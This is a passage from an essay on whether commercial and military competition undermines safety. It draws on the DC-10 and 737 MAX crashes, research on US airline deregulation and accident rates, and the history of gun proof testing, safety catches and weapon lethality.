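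On 3 March 1974 the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 blew off at about 11,000 feet after takeoff from Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control and all 346 people on board died. A metal plate that should have stopped anyone from forcing the door handle was missing, although McDonnell Douglas had recorded it as fitted before delivery. Nobody at the airport had looked through the small window that showed whether the pins were in place. The FAA therefore doubts that a directive would have saved this aircraft. But the second recommendation after Windsor concerned the floor, and adequate vents there could have saved the aircraft even after the door failed.

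Four days after the crash, the FAA made the door repairs compulsory, and it soon required a better locking system. In 1975 it ordered stronger or better-vented floors on every wide-body airliner, including the L-1011, the 747 and the Airbus A300. It did not review the door locks on other airliners until 1989, when a 747's cargo door opened near Hawaii and nine passengers were swept out and killed.

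Competition probably helped to cause the Paris crash. The strongest evidence is how the company and the FAA handled the warning from Windsor. They knew about the fault, had a draft order to fix it and had a reason to avoid publicity. But the rivalry might have done much less damage without a weak regulator, false maintenance records and a contract that punished a subcontractor for speaking up.

### What Lockheed did differently

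Lockheed had fallen behind in the same race, yet it gave the L-1011 more protection than the DC-10 in at least one important respect. Both aircraft had an engine in the tail, close to the pipes carrying the hydraulic fluid that moved the control surfaces. The DC-10 had three hydraulic systems, while the L-1011 had four, one with a valve that could stop fluid from draining out through broken pipes near the engine.

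Both designs later had a similar engine failure. In 1981 the fan of an L-1011's tail engine broke apart over New Jersey and disabled three of its four hydraulic systems, but the pilots landed safely using the fourth. In 1989 the fan of a DC-10's tail engine broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three of its hydraulic systems. The pilots steered with the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, but 111 of the 296 people on board died in the crash landing. The FAA then required a shutoff valve on the DC-10.

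The L-1011 shows that the race did not force a company to accept the DC-10's hydraulic design. But two accidents can't establish that one aircraft was safer overall, particularly since the fragments took different paths. The directive on floors also showed that the two aircraft shared at least one weakness.

Airlines didn't reward Lockheed enough for the extra protection. It sold about 250 L-1011s, lost a lot of money and stopped making airliners in the 1980s. McDonnell Douglas built 446 DC-10s, including 60 military tankers. Few people could see the value of a fourth hydraulic system until an engine exploded, and the delay to Lockheed's engines probably mattered more to buyers.

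A third DC-10 crash shows that airlines can also trade safety for money. In 1979 an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 during takeoff from Chicago, and 273 people died, two of them on the ground. Mechanics had been using a forklift to remove the engine and its mounting as one unit, which saved more than 200 hours of work but could crack the mounting. Continental Airlines had found such cracks twice. McDonnell Douglas knew about them, but nobody told the FAA or American Airlines, and no rule required anyone to.

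### The 737 MAX: one sensor

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft to replace the 737, which regulators had first approved in 1967. Then American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, decided to order hundreds of Airbus jets. In August 2011 Boeing committed to the 737 MAX, another update of the old design, because it could deliver an update years sooner than a new aircraft. The A320neo still entered service first, in January 2016, and the MAX followed in May 2017.

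The new engines were too large to fit in the old position under the 737's low wing, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. In some steep manoeuvres, the engines made the nose tend to rise too easily, so Boeing added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the main wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

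At first, MCAS required signals from two different kinds of sensor and could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees and made it rely on a single angle sensor. The aircraft had two such sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS did not compare their readings. If the sensor in use gave a wrong reading, MCAS could push the nose down, pause when the pilot pulled it up, and then push it down again.

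Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. One of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Most airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the two crashes that followed. On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia struggled with MCAS until a third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told them to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not mention this remedy in the maintenance log. The next morning, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another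 faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

### Whether competition explains the MAX

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressures first among the five main factors in the committee's report. The report describes a countdown clock and a survey about pressure on employees. Democratic staff wrote the report, but they drew on some 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

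However, pressure in the factory is weak evidence about these two crashes, because the fatal mistake was in the design. Aircraft built on a slower production line would have had the same software.

The link to competition is clearer in pilot training. Boeing sold the MAX partly on the promise that pilots of the previous 737 would need only a short computer course and no simulator training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more checks and training. In 2016 the chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without knowing how powerful the software had become.

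Rivalry with Airbus therefore helps to explain why Boeing updated an old aircraft and why it had an interest in keeping quiet about MCAS. It does much less to explain why MCAS relied on a single sensor. The aircraft already had a second one, and Boeing's eventual fix was largely a software change to compare the two. Making that change in 2016 would have cost little compared with the crashes. Boeing's engineers seem to have left out the comparison because they underestimated the danger, a mistake that a careful outside reviewer might have caught.

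The FAA had given much of that review to Boeing. Regulators have long relied on manufacturers in this way. In the 1950s de Havilland's inspectors checked its aircraft under the Air Registration Board's supervision. The Comet court considered having the board's inspectors do this instead, but concluded that the existing system was sound and gave makers a sense of responsibility. Boeing's version went further, because employees acting for the FAA approved parts of the design as well as the workmanship. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this system.

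Delegation makes sense because the people who know a new aircraft best usually work for its maker. But these employees depended on Boeing for pay and promotion. In the 2016 survey, nearly two fifths of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the rules, which the committee took as evidence that the rules were defective.

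Airbus faced the same competition but did not need anything like MCAS. The A320 stands higher off the ground and had room for larger engines, and its computerised controls were already more modern. Boeing was trying to catch up using an older aircraft that was harder to adapt. As with McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed, the two companies faced similar pressure but had different technical options.

### Repairs, courts and production limits since 2019

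Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. Before the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS so that it checks both sensors, acts only once each time they show too steep an angle, and can't overpower the pilots. Pilots must now train for MCAS failures in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and introduced penalties for managers who put pressure on them. The FAA also took over from Boeing the final approval of each new MAX.

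The US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. In January 2021 the department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and improved its compliance. In 2022 a jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot, the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges.

On 5 January 2024, two days before those three years ended, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to repair some rivets and put it back without its four bolts, and Boeing had no record of the removal. This accident is much better evidence about factory pressure than the two crashes. As with the missing plate on the Turkish DC-10, the records did not show that the work was unfinished.

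The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024. The department then negotiated a new deal, worth $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety, that spared Boeing a conviction. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the case at the government's request, although he wrote that the deal failed to hold Boeing to account. Some of the victims' families appealed. The same November, a jury in Chicago awarded more than $28 million to the family of a passenger who died in the Ethiopian crash, in the first civil case over the MAX to reach a verdict.

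The FAA responded to the missing bolts by limiting how fast Boeing could build the MAX. In January 2024 it capped production at 38 aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines, and Boeing planned to seek an increase to 47 during 2026. A few weeks before raising the limit, the FAA had begun letting Boeing approve some new aircraft itself again, in alternate weeks. Two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were years late and still lacked certification at the start of 2026.

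A production limit removes much of the reward for rushing, because aircraft above the limit can't leave the factory. But unlike a Formula One rule that slows every car, this limit applied only to Boeing, so Airbus remained free to build as many aircraft as it could.

### The second crash

| Aircraft | First accident | What happened next | Second crash | Deaths in second crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
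| Comet | Elba, January 1954 | Ten weeks on the ground, then a return without a known cause | Naples, 88 days after the first | 21 |
| DC-10 | Windsor, June 1972 | Repairs that the FAA did not make compulsory | Paris, nearly 21 months after the first | 346 |
| 737 MAX | Java Sea, October 2018 | Instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on new software | Ethiopia, 132 days after the first | 157 |

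The second crashes killed 524 people in total. Most or all of them would probably have lived if regulators had kept each aircraft on the ground until its maker had found and fixed the cause of the first accident.

Competition seems most dangerous after an accident. Before one, engineers may not know about a fault, but afterwards the maker has to decide how much to tell its customers and whether to stop deliveries while a rival keeps selling. The maker loses orders at once if it is too cautious, while another crash is only a possibility.

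But first accidents are also hard to interpret. Fire was a reasonable suspicion after Elba, and there were real questions about maintenance after the Lion Air crash. The FAA had less excuse in 2018, because it had estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. It judged the risk acceptable for the months Boeing needed to change the software.

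### How passengers and investors responded

Makers might be more careful if they expected to lose customers after a crash. Rose (1992) makes this argument about airlines in *Fear of Flying?*. Airlines may have little reason to cut safety spending, even when the rules would allow it, if passengers and insurers penalise a bad record. Economists could test the idea on a manufacturer after the 1979 Chicago crash, when the DC-10 received weeks of bad publicity and the FAA grounded it for more than a month.

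Arnold Barnett and Anthony Lofaso found little sign that passengers kept avoiding the DC-10 once it was flying again. A later study by Barnett and other colleagues found that DC-10 bookings fell sharply after the Sioux City crash in 1989 but recovered most of the loss within about two months. Many travellers choose a flight by its price and departure time and may not know which aircraft they will board.

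Investors reacted more strongly. Andrew Chalk, who studied McDonnell Douglas's share price around the Chicago crash, found that the company lost more value than lawsuits and repairs seemed likely to cost. This suggests that investors expected airlines to buy fewer of its aircraft. But regulators grounded the DC-10 less than two weeks after the crash, so it's difficult to separate investors' reaction to the crash from the effect of the grounding. The fall in value also came more than five years after the Paris crash, and over a different fault. If investors had punished the company that heavily for ignoring the warning from Windsor, it might have fixed the floor in time, but the most damning evidence, Applegate's memorandum, was still private.

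The MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, including compensation to airlines whose aircraft stood idle. Much of this cost arose because regulators grounded the aircraft. Boeing also lost ground to Airbus, whose A320 family overtook the 737 in October 2025 as the most delivered jet airliner in history. But most airlines kept their MAX orders. Airbus had already sold its production for years ahead and no other company made a comparable aircraft in large numbers, so an airline that cancelled would have faced a long wait for replacements.

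## Airlines after 1978: more price competition, unchanged safety rules

The airliner cases show how rivalry can influence particular decisions, but not whether stronger competition makes flying more dangerous overall. US airline deregulation is better evidence on that, because in 1978 Congress exposed airlines to much more competition while leaving the FAA in charge of safety.

Until 1978, a federal agency called the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. According to Oster's *Airline Safety After Deregulation* (2012), the board admitted almost no new airlines and rarely let one airline enter a route that another already served. It also made airlines keep unprofitable flights to small towns. Congress phased out these controls between 1978 and 1983. Airlines for America's *Safety Record of U.S. Air Carriers* (2022) notes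 that the 1978 law left safety regulation "very much in place".

The 1978 change is close to a natural experiment, but it has no control group because Congress deregulated the whole industry. Airlines also competed mainly on fares and schedules, so their record is better evidence about commercial pressure than about a race to be first.

### Accidents fell, but they were falling already

Bylow and Savage (1991), in *The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities*, counted 387 US airline accidents from 1968 to 1978 and 237 from 1979 to 1989, when there were many more flights. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, instead estimated the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it:

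death risk per flight = sum of the fraction of passengers killed on each flight / number of flights

A crash that kills everyone on board adds 1 to the sum, and a crash that kills half of them adds 0.5.

| Measure | Before deregulation | After deregulation |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per million departures | 6.5 (1968–1978) | 3.5 (1979–1989) |
| Death risk per flight, all domestic jet airlines | 1 in 2.5 million (1971–1978) | 1 in 7.4 million (1979–1986) |
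| Death risk per flight, established airlines | – | 1 in 11.8 million (1979–1986) |
| Death risk per flight, new airlines | – | 1 in 870,000 (1979–1986) |

Flying became safer after 1978, continuing a trend that was already decades old. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists 90 accidents in 1960 and 37 in 1975, although airlines flew more than twice as many miles in 1975. Nancy Rose therefore fitted a trend to accident rates from 1955 to 1977 and projected it forward. Rose found that the rates after 1978 stayed close to the projection, though those for 1987 to 1990 were slightly above it.

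The comparison looks less reassuring with more years of data. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, found that accidents per departure fell by about 8 percent a year in the 1970s and 2 percent a year in the 1980s, then rose slightly in the 1990s. By 1996 the rate was far above the level implied by the trend of the 1960s and 1970s. The averages of 6.5 and 3.5 don't show this slowdown, because most of the improvement had happened by about 1980.

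Savage doubts that deregulation caused the slowdown. Airlines had made large safety gains in the 1960s and 1970s, when they replaced propeller aircraft with jets and air traffic control improved. No comparable advance followed, and in 1996 airlines still relied heavily on Boeing 727s and DC-9s for domestic flights. Barnett and Higgins also found that foreign airlines were much safer in 1977–1986 than they had been before. The US law didn't apply to those airlines' home markets, so technology they shared with American airlines probably explains much of the improvement in both groups.

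Deaths per passenger-mile followed the old trend for longer than accidents did, falling roughly as before until a run of very deadly crashes from 1994 to 1996. But average journeys had grown longer, and most of the danger is in takeoff and landing, so the risk per mile would have fallen even if the risk per flight had not.

*Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) found that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978. Figures from before and after 1997 should be compared with care, because that year regulators moved aircraft with 10 to 30 seats into the same category as large airliners. Many accidents are minor, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports that fatal accidents fell from 71 in 1983–2000 to 23 in 2001–2017.

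The national figures therefore provide no evidence that deregulation made flying more dangerous than it was in 1978, but deregulation could still have slowed improvements in safety.

### New airlines

Barnett and Higgins think flying would have become safer still without deregulation, because the new airlines had about twelve times the death risk of the large established ones. Deseret News' *Risks of air travel in U.S. are tiny despite deregulation, study says* reports their estimate that the death risk would have been about 35 percent lower. The estimate assumes that passengers on the new airlines would otherwise have flown as safely as everyone else.

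They also write that the new airlines cut recent progress by nearly half. They seem to be comparing how many times safer flying became, which was about three times instead of nearly five. But the risk fell by only about a sixth less than it would have without the new airlines.

The evidence against new airlines rests on very few crashes. Only three of the 19 new airlines in the study had an accident that killed passengers on a domestic flight, and each had one. Studies of all accidents, including nonfatal ones, mostly found that new airlines did no worse than established ones. William Evans estimated that new airlines' accident rate was less than half that of established ones, possibly because the FAA watched newly approved airlines more closely.

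Savage's figures for 1991 to 1995 are less favourable. New jet airlines had about 50 percent more accidents and incidents per departure than established ones. Inexperience may explain part of the difference. Rose found that airlines that had flown more miles had fewer fatal accidents, and Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn found that pilot error caused nearly four times as many accidents per departure at new airlines as at the large established ones.

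### Low profits and missed targets

Competition can also leave airlines short of money. An airline close to bankruptcy has less reason to prevent a crash, because its owners can't lose more than they have invested. Other airlines may be unable to borrow enough for new aircraft or better training.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested for such a link with data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Her model was:

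expected accidents = departures × e^(a + b × last year's profit margin + other factors)

The other factors included the length of flights and the airline's experience. Using the previous year's profit avoids counting money an airline lost because of the accident itself. Rose estimated *b* at about −0.97, so higher profits went with fewer accidents. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher could expect 7.4 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

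The link became stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself in better and worse years, so it is unlikely to exist just because some managers were good at both profit and safety. Small airlines seemed to account for most of the effect: the same rise in margin implied roughly 14 to 19 percent fewer accidents for them, while large airlines showed no clear effect. The accident data were too limited to confirm that difference, but reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 supported it.

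These results don't show that deregulation itself reduced safety. As Savage points out, three quarters of the data came from before 1978, and the pattern could reflect richer airlines buying safer jets sooner. But he also had evidence from a 1986 survey by the pilots' union. Ten percent of respondents said their employer frequently pressed them to fly with more faulty equipment than the rules allowed, and another 40 percent said this happened sometimes. The union had an interest in criticising deregulation, but pilots at loss-making airlines were more likely than others to say that maintenance had got worse.

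Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) found a different pattern at 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. BYU reports that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, and became about 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that profits fell below or rose above it. Madsen thinks that people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realising it. The NASCAR drivers who crashed more often when rivals were close behind them in the rankings may have felt a similar pressure.

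Rose could not have detected this pattern with a model in which more profit always pushes risk in the same direction. The two findings still conflict for an airline doing much worse than usual, which should be especially dangerous according to Rose and relatively safe according to Madsen. Both findings indicate that financial pressure can affect safety even when every airline has to meet the same rules.

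### Commuter aircraft, crowded airports and empty roads

Once airlines could drop unprofitable routes, commuter airlines with smaller aircraft took over many flights to small towns. From 1979 to 1985, commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 on the large established airlines. But the biggest commuter airlines, which took over most of these routes, were safer than the rest and made fewer stops. Allowing for both differences, Oster and Zorn estimated 0.87 deaths per million trips on the big commuter airlines and 0.60 on the jets they replaced.

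The FAA did tighten safety rules for commuter airlines in 1978, with stricter requirements for training, maintenance and equipment. It had begun that work in the early 1970s for reasons other than deregulation. Commuter deaths per million boardings fell from 2.65 in 1970–1978 to 0.38 in 1986–1988, according to Oster. The stricter rules probably helped, as did larger aircraft with better engines, which growing traffic made worthwhile.

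Airports became more crowded too. Departures rose by 44 percent from 1978 to 1987. The government fired most of its air traffic controllers during a strike in 1981 and took years to replace them. Yet accidents caused by controllers' errors or by other aircraft fell at least as fast as accidents overall.

Savage combined the main effects in a rough estimate:

| Effect of deregulation | Change in deaths per year |
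|---|---|
| New jet airlines | +1.3 |
| Airlines in financial trouble | +2.5 |
| Commuter aircraft in place of jets | +5.2 to +8 |
| Less driving | −205 to −307 |

The estimate for financial trouble shows how rough these figures are. Airlines that had recently been in bankruptcy protection made about 960,000 departures a year, and the average rate was 17.7 deaths per million departures. Savage assumed from Rose's results that the troubled airlines' rate was 14.8 percent higher, which gives 2.5 extra deaths a year. The estimate treats Rose's correlation as cause and effect, and applies it to airlines of every size although she found no clear effect at large ones.

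The estimate for driving comes from Bylow and Savage, who calculated that deregulation cut fares by 8.6 percent and so reduced driving between cities, which was far more dangerous per mile than flying. They also accounted for air travelers tending to be safer drivers than average. Even a tenth of their estimate would outweigh the extra deaths in the air. But this gain arose because flying was safer than driving, and competition would have increased deaths if it had drawn people to something more dangerous than driving.

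### Why flying could become safer under pressure

Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, describe safety as the product of three things:

safety = f(economic incentives, government surveillance, infrastructure)

Deregulation changed the incentives, and ideally the government would have responded with more inspectors, controllers and runways. At first, the number of FAA inspectors per airline instead fell, from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985, and the agency admitted that it had not done most routine inspections. It began major audits in 1984 and imposed large fines on well-known airlines.

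Savage thinks the country was lucky to avoid major crashes by failing airlines in the early 1980s. Another possibility is that airlines were living off earlier investments in training and maintenance, in which case accidents should have increased later. A presidential commission found nothing to support this idea in 1988, and Oster saw no sign of it in the following decades.

Accidents that started with broken equipment also became rarer at established airlines after deregulation, which is evidence against widespread neglect of maintenance. Oster and Zorn found that these accidents fell by 71 percent per departure between 1970–1978 and 1979–1985, while accidents of all kinds fell by 54 percent. Mark Kennet studied 42 jet engines and found that airlines waited longer between workshop visits after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down, so some of the maintenance that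 airlines cut may have been unnecessary.

Technology also improved. Oster credits better pilot training and better aircraft, including devices that warn of high ground or other aircraft. Airlines bought much of this technology from the same few suppliers, so even an airline that invested little in safety research could benefit.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. It publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but can't force anyone to adopt them. Because the NTSB is independent of the FAA, it can also criticise the regulator, as it did over the DC-10 and Boeing. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said in January 2026 that human error is usually a symptom of deeper failures (Homendy (2026)). Other airlines would learn much less from an investigation that stopped at the pilot's mistake.

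Airlines also learn from mistakes that harm nobody. Madsen's data included more than six reported incidents for every accident. James Higgins explains in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* that aviation workers can report hazards anonymously and without punishment, because otherwise many would keep quiet. Analysts also study flight recorder data from ordinary flights and might notice, for example, that pilots are approaching a particular runway too fast.

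In 1997, airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to share safety information. They agreed that airlines would not compete on safety. US airlines share their best safety methods, which they would have a reason to keep to themselves in a race to the top. Oster warns that lawsuits and criminal charges after accidents could discourage people from sharing what they know.

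### What a crash costs an airline

Airlines still have commercial reasons to avoid crashes. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board from 1962 to 1985. On average, the airline's shares fell 1.3 percent on the first day of trading and lost about $12 million in value, in 1990 dollars, over the first two days. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found a larger fall, about 2.3 percent over two days, when the pilots were to blame. Higher insurance premiums explained between a third and a half of that loss. Insurance covers most of the immediate cost of the aircraft and compensation, so the rest may reflect investors' expectation that the airline would lose customers.

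Borenstein and Zimmerman found that before deregulation, airlines lost almost no passengers after a crash. After deregulation, an airline that had a crash lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, mostly within two months. Deregulation may have made it easier for passengers to switch, but the post-deregulation estimate comes from only 13 accidents and is barely statistically significant.

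Rose doubts that these studies can show how well the threat of losing customers keeps airlines safe. Passengers who already accept a small risk have little reason to change their minds after one crash, so a mild reaction doesn't prove that they would tolerate a careless airline. There was little sign that other airlines gained passengers or value when a rival crashed, so an airline may profit little from being safer than its competitors.

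### The record since 2009

After a Colgan Air crash killed 50 people in February 2009, nobody died in an accident on a US commercial airline until 2018, when an engine failure killed a Southwest passenger (Insurance Journal, 2019). Higgins puts the current risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. Worldwide, the International Air Transport Association, or IATA (2026), counted eight fatal accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025.

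One of those eight was the worst US air disaster since 2001. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB says in its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* that the design of the airspace around the airport posed an intolerable risk. That makes public infrastructure more to blame for the crash than price competition.

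In September 2026 a cargo aircraft flying for Amazon crashed in Miami and killed five people. CBS News' *21 Air, operator of plane in Miami crash, had prior safety complaints* (2026) reports that former employees had accused the contractor operating the aircraft of breaking safety rules. Cost pressure can reduce safety by leading companies to contract out flights, but the accusations don't establish why the aircraft crashed.

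Two months later, the journalist James Fallows argued in the New York Times Magazine that the foundations of American air safety might be weakening. The NTSB publicly attacked the article and insisted that flying remained extremely safe. *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* (Daleo, 2026) cites official data showing that accident rates have mostly fallen or held steady in recent years. Fallows accepted that flying was statistically safe. When fatal crashes are this rare, safeguards could weaken for years before the accident rate showed it.

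## Firearms: safer for the shooter, deadlier for the target

An airline and its passengers both want the aircraft to land safely, but a gun's user and target usually want opposite things. Gunmakers have spent centuries making guns less likely to burst or to fire when dropped. Armies also pay them to make guns better at killing, and guns have become much deadlier over the same period.

A gun's safety for the shooter can't always be separated from its danger to the target. A soldier whose rifle jams in a firefight may die as a result, so a reliable rifle protects its user by endangering the enemy. In a suicide, the shooter and the target are the same person, and suicides account for more than half of US gun deaths.

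Accidental gun deaths in the United States fell from about 1,900 in 1981 to roughly 500 a year in the early 2020s. Better guns explain only part of the decline, because fewer people hunt and more have had safety training. Over the same period, total gun deaths rose from about 34,000 a year to more than 46,000, roughly in line with the population.

### Burst barrels and the proof houses

A gun barrel has to contain high pressure, like a steamboat boiler, but inches from the user's face. A tester "proves" a barrel by firing a much heavier load through it than the owner normally would (Gun Mart, *Birmingham Proof House Visit*), and stamps the barrel if it survives.

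A royal charter of 1637 let London's Gunmakers' Company search for, test and mark handguns made within ten miles of the city or brought there for sale. Birmingham was making more guns than London by the early nineteenth century, and in 1813 Parliament gave it a proof house too, which Birmingham's gunmakers had asked and paid for. An official stamp let careful makers prove their quality to customers, who couldn't see a flaw inside a barrel and might otherwise buy from a careless maker who charged less.

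But the stamp didn't stop careless makers from cheating. Within two years, Parliament had decided that the 1813 law was too weak. The *Firearms Act, 1815* (Irish Statute Book) set a fine of up to £20 for using an unproved barrel, with half going to the informer. The maximum fine was 800 times the maximum fee of sixpence for testing an ordinary musket barrel. Even so, people were still forging proof marks decades later, according to the *Gun Barrel Proof Act 1868*. Nobody would forge a mark that customers ignored, so buyers evidently cared about safety, but forgers could attract those buyers without having their barrels tested.

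Rivalry therefore helped to create the Birmingham proof house, but the system also needed compulsory tests and penalties. The trade kept much of the control. Under the 1868 act, 15 elected gunmakers sat on the proof house's board with local magistrates and three councillors. The gunmakers had reason to stop rivals from cheating, but also to keep the test cheap.

These laws exempted guns made for the Crown's forces, which had their own inspectors. But military control didn't always protect soldiers. The US government's own armouries made the Springfield rifle of 1903 with no commercial rival rushing them, and some of the early ones exploded. The U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968) says that changes to the heat treatment and the steel didn't completely solve the problem until after the First World War.

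The United States has never required proof testing of civilian guns. Its manufacturers test barrels under voluntary industry standards, and burst barrels are rare there too. Good steel and the threat of lawsuits can apparently provide much of the protection that the British law does.

### Safety catches and dropped guns

Many early revolvers could fire if dropped on the hammer. In the 1890s the American company Iver Johnson began selling cheap revolvers that fired only if the user pulled the trigger, and it later advertised them with the slogan "Hammer the Hammer". Smith & Wesson had already introduced a pocket revolver with a safety lever in the grip. These companies competed on safety for customers who carried guns in their pockets and could easily imagine one going off by accident.

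Military buyers demanded other protections. The US cavalry wanted a thumb-operated safety catch on the Colt pistol that the Army adopted in 1911. During the Second World War, a Smith & Wesson revolver fell onto the deck of a warship, fired and killed a sailor. The Navy demanded a fix, and the company quickly redesigned the part that blocks the hammer.

Courts and legislators pushed makers too. Sturm, Ruger sold Old West-style revolvers that could fire if dropped with a cartridge under the hammer. It changed the design in 1973, and in 1982, as lawsuits over the older guns mounted, it began offering to convert them for free. Since 2001, California has required new handgun models to pass a drop test before dealers can sell them.

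A frightened person may forget to release a manual safety catch. In the early 1980s the Austrian army wanted a pistol that would not fire when dropped. Gaston Glock's winning design had internal blocks and a small tab in the trigger, which all released when the shooter pulled the trigger. Many American police forces then adopted the Glock, and rivals copied much of its design. Like the full-face helmet in Formula One, the Glock's protection could spread through competition because it barely slowed the user down.

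### From two shots a minute to several hundred

Military rivalry had a much clearer effect on how fast guns could fire. In 1841 Prussia adopted a breech-loading rifle, which soldiers could reload without standing up to ram a bullet down the barrel. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866, other European armies hurried to get breech-loaders. The United States had no comparable enemy on its borders, and its Army adopted a standard breech-loader 32 years after Prussia. During the Civil War, its ordnance officers had considered repeating rifles unreliable, and they tested the best-known one only after President Lincoln ordered them to.

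The American military historian Trevor Dupuy tried to measure how deadly weapons had become. His index multiplies several estimates:

lethality index = shots per hour × people hit per shot × chance that a hit disables × range factor × accuracy × reliability

| Weapon | Typical shots per minute | Dupuy's index |
|---|---|---|
| Flintlock musket, 18th century | 2–3 | 43 |
| Muzzle-loading rifle, mid-19th century | 2–3 | 102 |
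| Breech-loading rifle, late 19th century | about 10 | 153 |
| Springfield rifle, 1903 | about 15 | 495 |
| Machine gun, First World War | 450–600 | 3,463 |

By Dupuy's index, which assumes that the targets stand packed together in the open, a machine gun was about 80 times as deadly as a musket. But soldiers later spread out. Dupuy estimated that 100,000 troops occupied about 20 square kilometres in the Napoleonic Wars and almost 250 in the First World War. The Springfield rifle scores about 12 times as high as the musket, but its targets were spread over about 12 times the area, so on these figures a rifleman in 1917 was hardly more dangerous to the enemy than a musketeer in 1810.

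Dupuy corrected his index for this dispersion. He also found that armies tended to lose a smaller share of their men per day of battle as weapons improved, although battles came to last weeks or months. His inputs are partly guesswork, and the index leaves out training, ammunition supply and fear. It also rates the longbow above the first handheld firearms, so it omits some of the reasons armies switched to guns, such as the time needed to train an archer.

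Civilians in a crowd can't spread out the way an army can. In Las Vegas in 2017, a man with rapid-firing rifles shot more than 1,000 rounds at a concert in about ten minutes and killed 60 people. Dupuy's uncorrected index fits that situation much better than it fits a battlefield.

### Gatling's hope

Richard Gatling patented his hand-cranked, many-barrelled gun in 1862. He wrote in 1877 that he had watched soldiers leave for the Civil War and come back wounded, sick or dead, mostly from disease. He reasoned that if one man with a machine could do the work of a hundred, the gun would "supersede the necessity of large armies", and fewer men would be exposed to battle and disease. Gatling was selling the guns when he wrote this, so he may have made his motives sound better than they were.

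His reasoning worked only when the enemy had no such guns. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian force with machine guns, artillery and modern rifles killed more than 10,000 men and lost fewer than 50. Once both sides had machine guns, neither could safely send its soldiers home. The countries that fought the First World War mobilised more than 60 million men, and about nine million of them died. Artillery killed more of them than machine guns, but machine guns helped make attacks so deadly that the armies dug in for years.

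Disease did become a smaller share of military deaths, as Gatling had hoped, but mainly because of better medicine and sanitation.

### The M16 in Vietnam

An army that fears falling behind may also issue a gun before it works properly. Eugene Stoner designed the rifle that became the M16 in 1957 for ArmaLite, a private company. It was much lighter than the M14, which the Army's own designers had developed, and did exceptionally well in the first trial between the two. Many officers still preferred a heavier bullet and a longer range. *The M-16* (Durham, 2021), an Army staff college thesis, attributes the lack of the usual evaluation to the conflict between the rifle's supporters and opponents. Senior officials, up to the Secretary of Defense, forced the rifle through a shortened development instead.

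The Army then changed the ammunition. Time reported during the war that DuPont couldn't mass-produce the original powder to the required standard, so from 1964 most cartridges contained a powder from Olin Mathieson. The firearms writer Christopher Bartocci thinks the new powder was a reasonable choice, and it was cheaper. But nobody had tested it properly with the rifle before it reached Vietnam. The powder made the rifle fire faster than its parts could tolerate and left more dirt in it.

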